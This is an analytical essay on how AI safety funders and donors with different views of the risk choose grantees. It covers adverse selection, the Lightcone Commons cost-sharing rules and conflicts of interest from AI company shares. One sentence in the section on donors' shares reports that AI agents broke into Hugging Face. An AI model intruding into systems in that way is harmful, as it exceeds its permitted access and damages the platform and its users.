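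Now suppose the first funder rejects half of the proposals, good and bad alike, because they make sense only if catastrophe is near, and it doesn't think so. It judges the other half as before. The second funder, which does think catastrophe is near, would then see 75 proposals.

| Proposals the second funder sees | Share that are good | Share of its grants going to good projects |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50% | 70% |
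| 50, all refused on quality | 10% | 21% |
| 75, most passed over because of the first funder's view of the risk | 37% | 57% |

The last row would be the same if the first funder had skipped half of the proposals for lack of time. In either case, the second funder would do even better if it knew why the first funder had passed over each proposal. Among the 50 proposals passed over for reasons other than quality, 70 percent of its grants would go to good projects, the same share as if nobody had refused them.

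An alarmed donor should find out why a more moderate funder turned an applicant down. If the funder objected to the work's assumption that powerful AI will arrive soon, the refusal should carry little weight with a donor who shares that assumption. Any donor should worry, though, if the reason was that the applicant misrepresented earlier results. The funder may also have lacked the money. Late in 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published invented examples based on promising applications that it had turned down because it couldn't afford them.

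### The cases LTFF managers published

Applicants rarely learn much about why they were rejected, and other funders often don't ask. Linch Zhang, an LTFF manager, described some anonymized cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang 2023). Other funders or private donors later paid for many of these projects.

- An academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Zhang that it was already common.
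- An application had endorsements and fashionable language, but the managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.
- Earlier grantees had produced mediocre results, or none at all, and wanted more money.
- Another funder warned of serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field.
- Zhang found evidence of integrity problems serious enough to refuse an applicant.
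- Some donors had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do so, when it had already rejected several of them.

Zhang did not give an applicant's level of alarm as the reason for refusal in any of these cases. However, he chose the cases partly because they illustrated possible harm, so they don't show how common each reason was. He wrote that the main reason for refusals was that the expected results did not justify the cost.

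In one case, though, while Zhang was looking into minor concerns about an applicant, another funder made the grant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true, and concluded that too much caution can be harmful.

A commenter thought several of the refusals were subjective judgments that other funders should make for themselves. For example, funders should not pass on an acquaintance's opinion that an applicant's published work lacked rigor. Zhang replied that he considered the claim of novelty in the first case a problem of character. A funder told only that the proposal was weak would not know this.

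Zhang's reasons for keeping refusals private included confidentiality, lack of time and the danger that other funders would copy the LTFF's judgment. The LTFF and one Open Philanthropy team had nonetheless been sharing some information for about a year. Sharing information can warn funders about dishonest applicants, but it can also spread an unfair rumor that the applicant may never get a chance to answer.

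### The most optimistic funder and the single gatekeeper

Having many independent funders creates a danger known as the unilateralist's curse. If any one of them can pay for a project, the funder with the most favorable opinion decides whether it goes ahead. If each of ten funders independently has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 65 percent.

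The same arithmetic helps good projects that are hard to recognize. If each funder has a 30 percent chance of recognizing such a project, a sole funder will miss it 70 percent of the time, but ten independent funders will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. Zhang worried about funders who support anything that looks good to them, but he also thought closely coordinated funders might all make the same mistakes.

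A member of Manifund's team replied to Zhang that the best projects probably do far more good than the worst do harm. The team member gave the example of 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest achieve nothing. Funding all of them would produce a total of +600, while a cautious funder might miss the only valuable one. If instead two projects were worth +1,000 each and three were worth −1,000 each, funding everything would produce −1,000, and careful selection would be essential. Manifund had consulted the LTFF or another funder, Lightspeed Grants, on only 2 of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it did not want to bother them.

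Another commenter objected that an investor in a failed company loses only the money invested, while a bad AI safety grant can damage the field. The commenter's examples included grants to a combative, unconvincing spokesperson and to someone careless with dangerous information.

Funders with different levels of alarm may also disagree about which projects are harmful. A very alarmed donor might see research that makes models more useful as a step toward disaster, while a moderate donor might think that a campaign predicting extinction will discredit the field. If each could veto the other's grants, neither project would be funded. When they decide separately, both can go ahead, even if one of them is harmful.

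## Individual donors and new fortunes from AI companies

People who give away their own money don't have to persuade a committee, so their view of the risk can directly determine whom they fund. Michael Dickens, for example, publishes long explanations of where he donates. His gifts are small for the field. He has given $15,701 to four projects on Manifund since 2024. He planned to give $40,000 in 2024 and another $40,000 in 2025, including gifts outside Manifund.

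### From a view of the risk to a grantee

Dickens had worried about AI for about a decade before he gave much money to reduce the risk. He disliked the cause, partly because people who talked about human extinction often ignored animals. In 2024 he decided his dislike was a poor reason to give elsewhere, and then had to choose between technical research and policy.

He doubted that researchers would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, before somebody built superintelligence. His median guess was that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. He reasoned that a gift to alignment research, like a vote that breaks a tie, makes the difference only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what the problem requires. He was too unsure of both figures to rule this out, so he built a rough model.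 In it, a dollar for policy was about three times as valuable as a dollar for research, and slightly more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. Research was more valuable if there was close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help.

Dickens chose policy before using the model. He wrote that if its results had favored another option, he would have adjusted the model, and that he would have changed his mind only if no reasonable inputs supported policy. The model still shows how much the choice depends on how hard a donor thinks alignment is.

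Within policy, Dickens preferred advocacy to research. He was 70 percent confident that going from no regulation to mediocre regulation matters more than going from mediocre to good, and 90 percent confident that advocacy was more neglected. He also opposed waiting for carefully tailored rules. He argued that nobody knows enough about alignment to write a law that permits safe systems and forbids dangerous ones, and that AI might arrive before the drafting was finished. He would accept heavy economic costs to avoid even one extra percentage point of extinction risk, which led him to support advocacy for a pause in AI development.

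By late 2025, he wanted a global ban on superintelligence until somebody proved it safe. He did not expect the campaign to succeed, but he thought it was the least bad plan available.

Dickens put the chance of disaster at around 50 percent. MIRI wants much the same ban as he does but puts the chance above 95 percent, which he considers too high. He thinks that even someone who put it at 40 percent should do what MIRI does. Anyone who guessed his estimate from his grants would therefore probably guess too high.

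Scott Alexander, one of SFF's recommenders that year, disagreed with Dickens about the remedy. Alexander suspected that the outcome depended mostly on how much effort the leading companies put into alignment when AI was progressing fastest. He thought executives might decide in a single meeting whether to assign 10 or 20 percent of their AI workers to alignment, and would assign fewer if they associated it with political enemies. He leaned toward activism that achieved a lot relative to the company goodwill it used up, and toward preparing a pause campaign for later, when the danger would be more obvious. Dickens became less certain, but replied that this strategy works only if alignment is fairly easy, progress is gradual and the companies are open to persuasion. Alexander sounded no more hopeful than Dickens, as his gut feeling was that nothing anyone did would matter.

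### Agreeing with a group and filling a gap

A donor may support a group because they agree with it or because nobody else will pay. Most donors consider both, roughly like this:

value of a gift = value of the work × chance that no one else would fund it

Suppose a donor thinks one group's work is worth 10 points per dollar and another's is worth 4. If other funders are 90 percent likely to cover the first group's needs and 10 percent likely to cover the second's, a dollar to the first is worth 1 point on average and a dollar to the second is worth 3.6. The donor therefore gives to the second group, even though they rate its work lower.

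Dickens reviewed 28 organizations in 2024, and some of his decisions show the two considerations pulling apart.

| Organization | His opinion of its work | Its need for money, as he saw it | Decision in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Good, especially the 2023 pause letter | Very low: an endowment of $400M | No gift |
| Center for AI Safety | Some excellent work, some less useful | Low: $9M from Open Philanthropy | No gift |
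| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Mostly irrelevant to extinction, some of it harmful | Low: $105M from Open Philanthropy | No gift |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Serious proposals, but from the Netherlands, which has little influence on AI | High | Would give with a larger budget |
| PauseAI US | The best group organizing protests | High | $30,000 |

He liked the Future of Life Institute's advocacy but gave it nothing, so agreement was not his only criterion. He also wrote that protests appealed to him partly because institutional funders dislike them, so an individual donor can achieve more by funding them.

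In 2024 he preferred not to support anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he counted its approval against a grantee, not because he assumed the grantee had enough money. He was 80 percent confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment about AI policy, favoring groups that behaved respectably and played down the risk of extinction. He trusted SFF the most among grantmakers.

PauseAI US needed the money. It had received several speculation grants but was surprised to get nothing in SFF's main round, and it had only enough to last until the end of 2024 (PauseAI US, 2024). Perhaps no recommender strongly favored it, or the panel thought it should get no more than the speculation grants it had already received, which SFF subtracts from its awards. A later fundraising appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, gives the group's projected annual budget as $440,000, for a staff of three,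 and sets a goal of raising $1 million for 2026. Dickens's planned gift of $40,000 would have covered about a month of that $440,000 budget, but it would be a negligible share of Redwood Research's budget.

Donors who fund groups that others have passed over risk adverse selection, because the other funders may have had good reasons to say no. A critic who commented on *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), Dickens's account of his choices, accused PauseAI US of deception and said donations to it did more harm than good. The critic wanted the case for AI risk to succeed, and recommended PauseAI Global instead because that group's leaders had corrected some claims when challenged. A large funder might also have noticed the conduct the critic objected to. Dickens had spent only an hour or two on each organization and didn't show the groups his reviews before publishing.

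He did try to correct for community ties and, unlike most funders, reported doing so. He had friends at Palisade, which he ranked fourth, and thought he might have ranked it third if he had not tried to resist the bias.

If a large funder began paying for PauseAI US, donors who gave because it lacked money would give elsewhere, while those who gave because they agreed with it might continue. That would make the two motives easier to tell apart. Dickens has used the argument for funding neglected work against his own favorite cause, pause advocacy. In 2025 he supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI aligned with human wishes had a 20 percent chance of being bad for animals, and pointed out that work on this problem received much less than 20 percent as much money as AI safety. He stayed with pause advocacy because he thought it might be even more neglected.

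### Vitalik Buterin

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a nominal value of about $665 million. The institute's resulting endowment, which led Dickens to look elsewhere, is close to Coefficient Giving's total AI funding for 2025, so one person's gift can make an organization independent of all other funders' preferences. Buterin gave the money two years before the institute published its pause letter, so the letter can't have been his reason for giving.

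Buterin's own view of the risk is hard to rank by level of alarm. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes two schools of thought about AI. One expects a technological revolution as large as the Industrial Revolution, and the other thinks superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Buterin has "medium confidence" in his views and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

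The essay is about what worried people inside AI companies should do. Under "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world would resign and explain why to governments and the press. Scott Alexander opposes this and wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make the technology safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also warns that if several laboratories adopted the plan, each would see the others as a threat.

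Buterin's alternative combines publicly available models, defenses spread among many people, cryptographic checks and international oversight. He calls the approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he looks for technologies that would make defending easier relative to attacking. Many people who expect a catastrophe would object to making models public, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are online. A researcher seeking Buterin's support would probably do better to offer a defensive tool than to argue for a higher estimate of the risk.

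Buterin doesn't want an immediate halt either. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a stop to new AI data centers, Buterin replied that the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be better than a complete stop (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*). He was concerned that limits on large facilities could harm smaller, decentralized ones. A cut that large would affect a laboratory almost as much as a pause, but Buterin would hold it in reserve, while PauseAI wants to stop now.

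### Longview's public and private funds

Most donors don't want to review 28 charities themselves. Longview offers them a pooled fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690. Longview's staff choose grants based on how much they expect a project to reduce risk and whether the public case for it will appeal to a wide range of donors.

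That requirement probably favors moderate applicants, or at least moderate language. A contributor who thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and one who thinks the chance is 60 percent can both approve of testing whether models help people make biological weapons, but only the second is likely to approve of a project that makes sense if the world has three years left. The six grants of 2025 fit this pattern. They paid for work on AI governance in the United States and Europe, training for future officials, US–Chinese discussions of AI and arms control, and research on what AI systems can do.

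Donors who give more than $100,000 can use Longview's private funds, which report only to their donors. Longview says this lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. It directed more than $50 million in 2025, of which the public fund handled about 3 percent. An applicant too speculative for the public fund's 2,171 donors might still appeal to the private funds, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out.

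Longview's clients can also choose between funds with different priorities. One donor publicly endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on the possible welfare of AI systems. He expected the second fund to pay for general research and recruitment that would do little to prevent an AI takeover or improve the very long-term future. The fund's manager replied that its goal was to improve the long-term future if no takeover happened, and that he gave less weight to preventing a takeover. They disagreed about which grants would help rather than how likely a takeover was.

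### The money from Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners gave away 10 percent a year, that would be $37 billion. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, but noted that it would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy. If donors put 5 percent of that $37 billion into AI safety, they would add about $1.85 billion a year, roughly what all the funders in this field expect to give in 2026.

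Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported a valuation of about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to Fortune's October report on the company's share structure. At that price, a founder who owned 1 percent of the company would have pledged about $14 billion, or 34 times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI in 2025. But the pledge doesn't oblige anyone to spend the money on AI safety, or to spend it soon, and its value will change with the share price.

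Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Berger denies that his organization belongs to one side of the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient Giving did not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry as others. He also said he had no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give through it, because they are just a group of individuals.

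Individual donors may disagree with one another. Hundreds of AI company employees with shares to give away could each follow a different strategy, whereas a foundation usually has one. Some will ask Coefficient Giving or Longview for advice, and others will give to people they know. If donors use private funds, the public may never learn which grants they paid for.

The OpenAI Foundation works in some of the same areas as Coefficient Giving, especially AI resilience. It also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. When one funder hires from another, the two may come to judge applicants similarly, even though their money comes from different sources. Outsiders can't compare the two funders' choices in AI resilience until the foundation publishes its grants in that area.

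### Do AI fortunes discourage funding for a halt?

A donor who holds shares in AI companies and funds a campaign to halt AI development would probably lose wealth if the campaign succeeded, because a halt would cut the value of the shares. Grantees have a similar conflict of interest. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyze the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depended on the stock market listings of AI companies, which groups like Redwood scrutinize.

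The donors' beliefs may influence their giving more than their shares do. Employees who thought it indefensible to build advanced AI were less likely to join Anthropic or OpenAI, and some who came to that view after joining resigned, as SURA recommends. The largest fortunes will tend to belong to people who stayed. They could still think that careful companies should be at the frontier after selling all their shares, so we would expect little of their money to go to pause advocacy even if none of them considered the share price.

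Jaan Tallinn fits neither explanation well, since he invested early in Anthropic and wants a global off-switch for AI. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. In reply to a critic, he argued that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, so his refusal would not have stopped them. He added that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed most if AI progresses quickly. For example, a donor might hold shares that would be worth $3 billion if AI advanced fast and $500 million if it stalled. That donor would have six times as much to spend in the more dangerous scenario. A halt would shrink the donor's fortune but also reduce the need for it, so a donor who cared only about safety would have no reason to oppose a halt.

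The critic thought that backing from people known to care about safety had helped Anthropic win acceptance, and that investing in a company makes it socially harder to criticize it later. Tallinn agreed that his investment signaled approval. This had given him pause, and he had discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI before investing. He also thought that well-regarded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was unsure. It was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined.

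His argument works better as a defense of owning the shares than as a guarantee of good judgment. A donor can sincerely want a halt if the evidence supports it, and still be slow to accept evidence that would cost them half their fortune. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and Tallinn named a shortage of ready cash as one limit on his giving. The shares could be worth the most when little time remains to spend the money. Anthropic's listing should make its shares easier to sell.

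The critic also thought Tallinn's published priorities were too soft on AI companies. He argued that off-switches and speed limits were elaborate schemes that laboratories could go along with and later undermine, and that the money would do more by helping local residents block data centers. Tallinn replied that the list of priorities was out of date and passed the criticism on to the people revising it. Blocking data centers and requiring an off-switch would both cost AI companies money if they worked, so the disagreement isn't good evidence that Tallinn was protecting his investment.

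Moskovitz and Tuna have handled their stake differently. Coacci reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that they moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. This limits how much they can personally gain from those shares. But the charitable money still grows if Anthropic does well, so their grantees have an interest in the company's success. That interest also complicates Berger's claim to have less at stake than others, although he was talking about the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI, not money.

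Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy and once oversaw its grantmaking, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy's staff for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. By then he did little work on grants, and he wanted to end any confusion about his role in funding decisions, particularly given his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board at the time and has since joined Anthropic.

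One reader said that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money in an AI pause, and asked whether he would sell. Karnofsky replied that the decision was his wife's, that she did not plan to sell all her equity, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He added that he could not claim to be impartial about a company she ran even if she owned none of it. He also wrote that he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares.

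Karnofsky's statement counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, that people with money in AI companies are unwilling to support a pause. A 2026 statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also counts against it. Its backers, who included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, warned that society might need "the option to buy time" before AI progress outran human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing that governments be able to block risky training, though he still opposes a general pause.

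Grants are better evidence than public statements of whether donors' shares in AI companies influence them, because funding a campaign takes more commitment than making a statement. SFF, which gets most of its money from Tallinn, has funded MIRI and PauseAI Global, both of which want to stop the work that made his Anthropic shares valuable. The recent large grantees that Coefficient Giving has named include no group campaigning for a halt, which is consistent with the suspicion that shares influence grants. But a funder with no shares might make the same choices if it were unsure which policies would help. Buterin, whose fortune comes from cryptocurrency, also prefers a control that could be used later if needed to an immediate stop. Comparing what donors funded before and after they acquired a stake would be a better test, but this is hard to do because hardly anyone was campaigning for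 a pause when Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in 2021.

Pause groups don't need most of the new donors to agree with them. If PauseAI US received one dollar in every 10,000 of the $37 billion a year that Ransohoff projects, it would get $3.7 million a year, more than eight times its budget. A few dissenting employees with valuable shares could give that much.

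## Joint funding by donors who disagree

Donors who give separately still affect one another, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may want to support the same group, and each would prefer the other to pay. Investors like to go first because an early dollar buys a larger share of a company, but donors get no such reward. Lightcone Commons says on its website that everyone in non-profit funding wants to go last, because a donor whose favorite projects already have money can spend more on projects that nobody else would support.

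Suppose Tom is very worried about AI, Maya is moderately worried, and each has $1 million to give. Both like a laboratory that tests AI systems and needs $600,000. Tom also likes a campaign to halt AI development, which Maya considers worthless. Maya also likes a fellowship for future officials, which Tom considers worthless. Each donor values every $100,000 the lab receives at 3 points and every $100,000 their other choice receives at 2 points, and gives that other choice whatever they don't give the lab.

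| Who pays for the lab | Halt campaign gets | Fellowship gets | Tom's score | Maya's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom alone | $400,000 | $1M | 26 | 38 |
| Maya alone | $1M | $400,000 | 38 | 26 |
| Each pays half | $700,000 | $700,000 | 32 | 32 |
| Nobody | $1M | $1M | 20 | 20 |

Each donor does best if the other pays, so each has a reason to wait. If both wait too long, the lab closes and they get the worst result in the table, even though both wanted to fund it.

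The campaign's income also depends on Maya, even though she would never give to it. If she and Tom have been splitting the lab's costs and she pulls out, Tom will still think the lab is the best use of his money. He will replace her $300,000 with money he would have given the campaign, whose income will fall from $700,000 to $400,000. A moderate donor can therefore reduce an alarmed group's income by no longer funding a different group that she and the alarmed group's donor both support.

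Something similar may have happened when Good Ventures stopped supporting Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs Lightcone Commons. SFF's recommenders could have given the money for Lightcone's 2025 grant to other groups, though they might have given Lightcone much of it anyway. Moskovitz paid for most of the 2026 grant, which left more of Tallinn's money for other groups.

Funders sometimes settle these questions privately. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decisions*, the LTFF and the EA Meta Fund shared the cost of a two-year post at Harvard for the psychologist Lucius Caviola. Some of his planned research was about effective altruism, which suited the Meta Fund, and some was about concern for the long-term future, which suited the LTFF. The two funds could therefore support the grant for different reasons. But deals like this require each funder to know what the other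 is considering, and someone has to negotiate each one.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Lightcone Commons replaces this bargaining with a general rule. In *Lightcone Commons*, the platform's announcement, Habryka (2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Each donor submits a funding order that specifies which project should get their first dollars, how much it should get before the next project becomes equally good, and so on until the money runs out. Funding orders serve the same purpose as the marginal value functions that SFF's recommenders draw. Donors who don't want to judge projects can instead rank evaluators, who submit their own funding orders.

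When several donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving in that round. In the announcement's example, one donor would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

| Budgets for the round | Tom pays | Maya pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $50,000 | $100,000 |
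| Tom $10M, Maya $5M | $66,667 | $83,333 |
| Tom $5M, Maya $10M | $33,333 | $116,667 |

The project gets $150,000 in every case, because the budgets affect only who pays. It doesn't get $250,000, because each limit applies to the project's total funding from all donors.

The same rule applies to evaluators. If one evaluator is directing $6 million and another $2 million, and both want a lab to receive $400,000, they contribute $300,000 and $100,000. Each then has more left for their other choices than if they had funded the lab alone. Evaluators don't know in advance how much they will direct, so Habryka advises them to rank more projects than they expect to fund.

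Near the end of a round, if any donor changes their budget or order, all the others get a chance to respond. The round closes only when every donor has approved their own list of grants, so they all commit at the same time. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka will permanently ban anyone who doesn't.

Urgent grants have a similar safeguard. A donor can give a trusted person, called a direct grantor, a budget to spend immediately. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project wins a larger award in the next round, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the grantor's budget, so paying early costs the grantor nothing.

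The rule doesn't fully end the waiting game. It counts only the money that donors bring to the round, so Tom could give $500,000 directly to the halt campaign and bring only the other $500,000. He would then owe a third of the lab's costs instead of half, and the campaign would get $800,000 instead of $700,000. Maya could also leave the round before it closed and hope that Tom would pay for the whole lab. Lightcone Commons calls its rule "good enough", which seems fair for donors who expect to work together again and would notice a partner who kept using these tactics.

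### Grants that nobody can veto

Habryka does not let donors or evaluators block one another's grants. He hopes people with very different worldviews will criticize one another's plans and still share the cost of whatever they all like. Lightcone's staff can decline to process a grant through the platform's non-profit or company, but the donor can still pay the grantee directly.

Without vetoes, the platform does nothing to prevent the unilateralist's curse, since a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic donor.

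A donor who objects strongly to someone else's grant can still leave. If Maya withdrew in protest at the halt campaign, Tom would have to pay for the whole lab or let it close. If he paid, the campaign would lose $300,000, just as it would if she had left for another reason. The threat to leave can therefore work as a partial veto, especially for donors with large budgets who share many grantees with the others.

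Several donors might also have to cut their budgets at once. Chen raised this possibility when he asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter quoted an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Lightcone Commons can shift costs from a donor who has lost money to others who have not, but this helps little if the largest donors all lose money together.

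### Who planned to take part

Habryka initially expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. His tentative list of funders, published in July 2026, adds up to about $24.3 million.

| Funder | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5M |
| An anonymous donor | At least $3M |
| Another anonymous donor | At least $2M |
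| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2M |
| ARM Fund | About $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

Tallinn's condition works like the matching pledges he introduced at SFF, but it applies to donors instead of grantees. Lightcone Commons gives no special treatment to matching pledges from applicants, although its largest planned contribution, Tallinn's, was a matching pledge. The other donors had a reason not to wait for Tallinn, because he would give nothing unless they did.

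On these figures, the planned contributions other than Moskovitz's came to about $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn's condition required, though the anonymous donors might have given more than their minimum. Moskovitz's $5 million could therefore have released $10 million from Tallinn, who was more alarmed about the risk, even if the two men supported completely different projects.

Moskovitz also planned to give $10 million over the platform's first year if the first round went well. Lightcone Commons partly addresses his earlier worry about being blamed for other people's grants. He can read nearly all the evaluations before committing any money, choose the evaluators himself or fund projects directly, and leave if he dislikes the result. But he can't stop other donors from using the platform to fund people he finds objectionable, so some risk to his reputation remains.

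Moskovitz's $5 million is small beside the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The rule for sharing costs doesn't count money given elsewhere, so Moskovitz counts as a donor half the size of Tallinn. If the two men wanted the same project equally, Tallinn would pay two-thirds of their combined share.

### Did donors follow evaluators who agreed with them?

Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round:

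- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI
- Nate Soares, MIRI's president
- Yafah Edelman, chief strategy officer at Epoch AI
- Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI writer
- Caleb Parikh, who led both the LTFF and the ARM Fund
- Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger
- Habryka himself

Yudkowsky and Soares were obvious choices for very alarmed donors, but a moderate donor's likely choice is less clear. Edelman's organization tracks AI progress and doesn't campaign for a halt, but its work is poor evidence of Edelman's own view of the risk. Habryka also hoped to recruit people from elsewhere in the field, including Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Coefficient Giving. None of them had agreed to take part when he published the list.

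Habryka planned to announce the recommendations by about 23 October. By November, according to Manifund, Lightcone Commons expected the round to distribute $45 million, nearly twice the total in July. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round. The July list is a poor guide to the final choices because so much money arrived later and donors could change their rankings until the round closed. The list shows which evaluators were available but not whether donors followed the ones who shared their views.

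A list of grants alone would not answer that question either. If Tallinn's money went to MIRI, for example, he might have followed Soares or another evaluator who liked MIRI, or chosen it himself. A proper test would compare each donor's ranking of the evaluators with what the donors and evaluators had previously said about AI risk. This would be better than comparing separate foundations' grant lists, because everyone on the platform can consider the same applications and evaluators.

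Even then, a donor might follow Yudkowsky for reasons other than his alarm about AI. Habryka personally selects the evaluators donors can choose from, unless a donor brings in their own. Several of his first choices have long been part of the rationalist community, and a donor who trusts that community might prefer them whatever their views on the risk.

### Whether the platform strengthens sorting

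Donors on the platform can decide fastest by following an evaluator they already trust. Habryka estimates that this takes two or three hours, compared with about 10 for donors who first get to know the available evaluators and about 50 for those who choose projects without one. Busy donors will probably follow someone they already trust, and people often trust those who share their view of the world.

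Evaluators have a financial reason to attract such donors. They receive 2 percent of the money they direct, so an evaluator trusted with $5 million earns $100,000. Some might soften their views to appeal to more donors, and others might do better as the obvious choice for donors with one particular outlook. Unlike SFF's recommenders, evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. An alarmed evaluator and a moderate one could evaluate different groups and never discuss their disagreements, though Habryka expects donors to give less money to evaluators who avoid debate.

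Other features expose donors to groups they would not have looked for. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor can see each application, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. The platform has also imported applications from the LTFF, Manifund and a site called grantmaking.ai. An alarmed group that would never have approached Moskovitz because it expected a refusal can therefore reach him without applying separately. Even donors who bring in applicants with a particular interest have to share them. For example, the non-profit Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund with its own application page, but its applicants also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

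An organization can submit several applications, and different donors can fund different ones. One that does technical research and campaigns for a halt, for example, could get research money from a moderate donor and campaign money from an alarmed one. In Good Ventures' 2024 exit, by contrast, an objection to one area could cost an organization all of its funding. Even with separate grants, the moderate donor may indirectly support the campaign if the research grant frees up unrestricted money for it.

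Donors can also read evaluations and watch recordings of evaluators debating. This should reduce adverse selection, because donors no longer have to guess why others rejected an applicant. However, evaluators can restrict sensitive evaluations to a smaller audience, and the most damaging information about an applicant is often sensitive.

The platform will probably strengthen sorting in the choice of evaluators, because donors have so little time. It will probably also make it easier for individual groups to find a donor who likes them. The published grants may make sorting look weaker than it is. If Maya had paid for the lab alone, she and Tom would have had no grantees in common. Under the cost-sharing rule, both fund it, although neither has changed their mind. Researchers who compare grant lists from before and after 2026 could easily mistake the effect of cost sharing for growing agreement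 among donors.

### The staff who read applications first

Lightcone's employees see applications before the evaluators do. Habryka dropped SFF's requirement for a speculation grant, and a screening team reads each application when it arrives. Several employees rate it from one to five stars, and the team adds subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text.

A commenter on the announcement asked whether the staff would check only for clarity and completeness or would judge a project's likely impact by their own criteria, and whether their ratings would significantly affect where the money went. They could, because evaluators have little time. Habryka asks established evaluators for at least 20 to 30 hours per round, and Lightcone hopes to attract thousands of applications. If 1,000 arrived, an evaluator with 30 hours would have less than two minutes for each. Many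 would probably start with the projects that had the most stars. An employee who expected advanced AI soon might give a slow research program two stars, and a moderate evaluator who would have liked it might never open the application.

Lightcone Commons screens applications less strictly than SFF, because a low star rating doesn't exclude anyone. Evaluators can ignore the ratings and can recommend groups that never applied. But the raters all work for one organization, whose head also selects most of the evaluators and is one himself. At SFF, by contrast, an applicant can get past the filter by convincing any one of 30 to 40 speculators.

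Some evaluators also raise money for their own groups. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) published an appeal in *Giving Tuesday* for Balsa Research, a group he works with that wants to reform an American shipping law and was seeking $650,000. Yudkowsky and Soares have similar ties to MIRI, and Habryka to Lightcone. The announcement doesn't restrict which organizations an evaluator may recommend, so donors have to watch for these conflicts themselves. The influence of the stars would be easier to measure, because Lightcone could hide them from half of the evaluators for one round and see whether the two halves chose different projects.

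## Where grantees at different levels of alarm get their money

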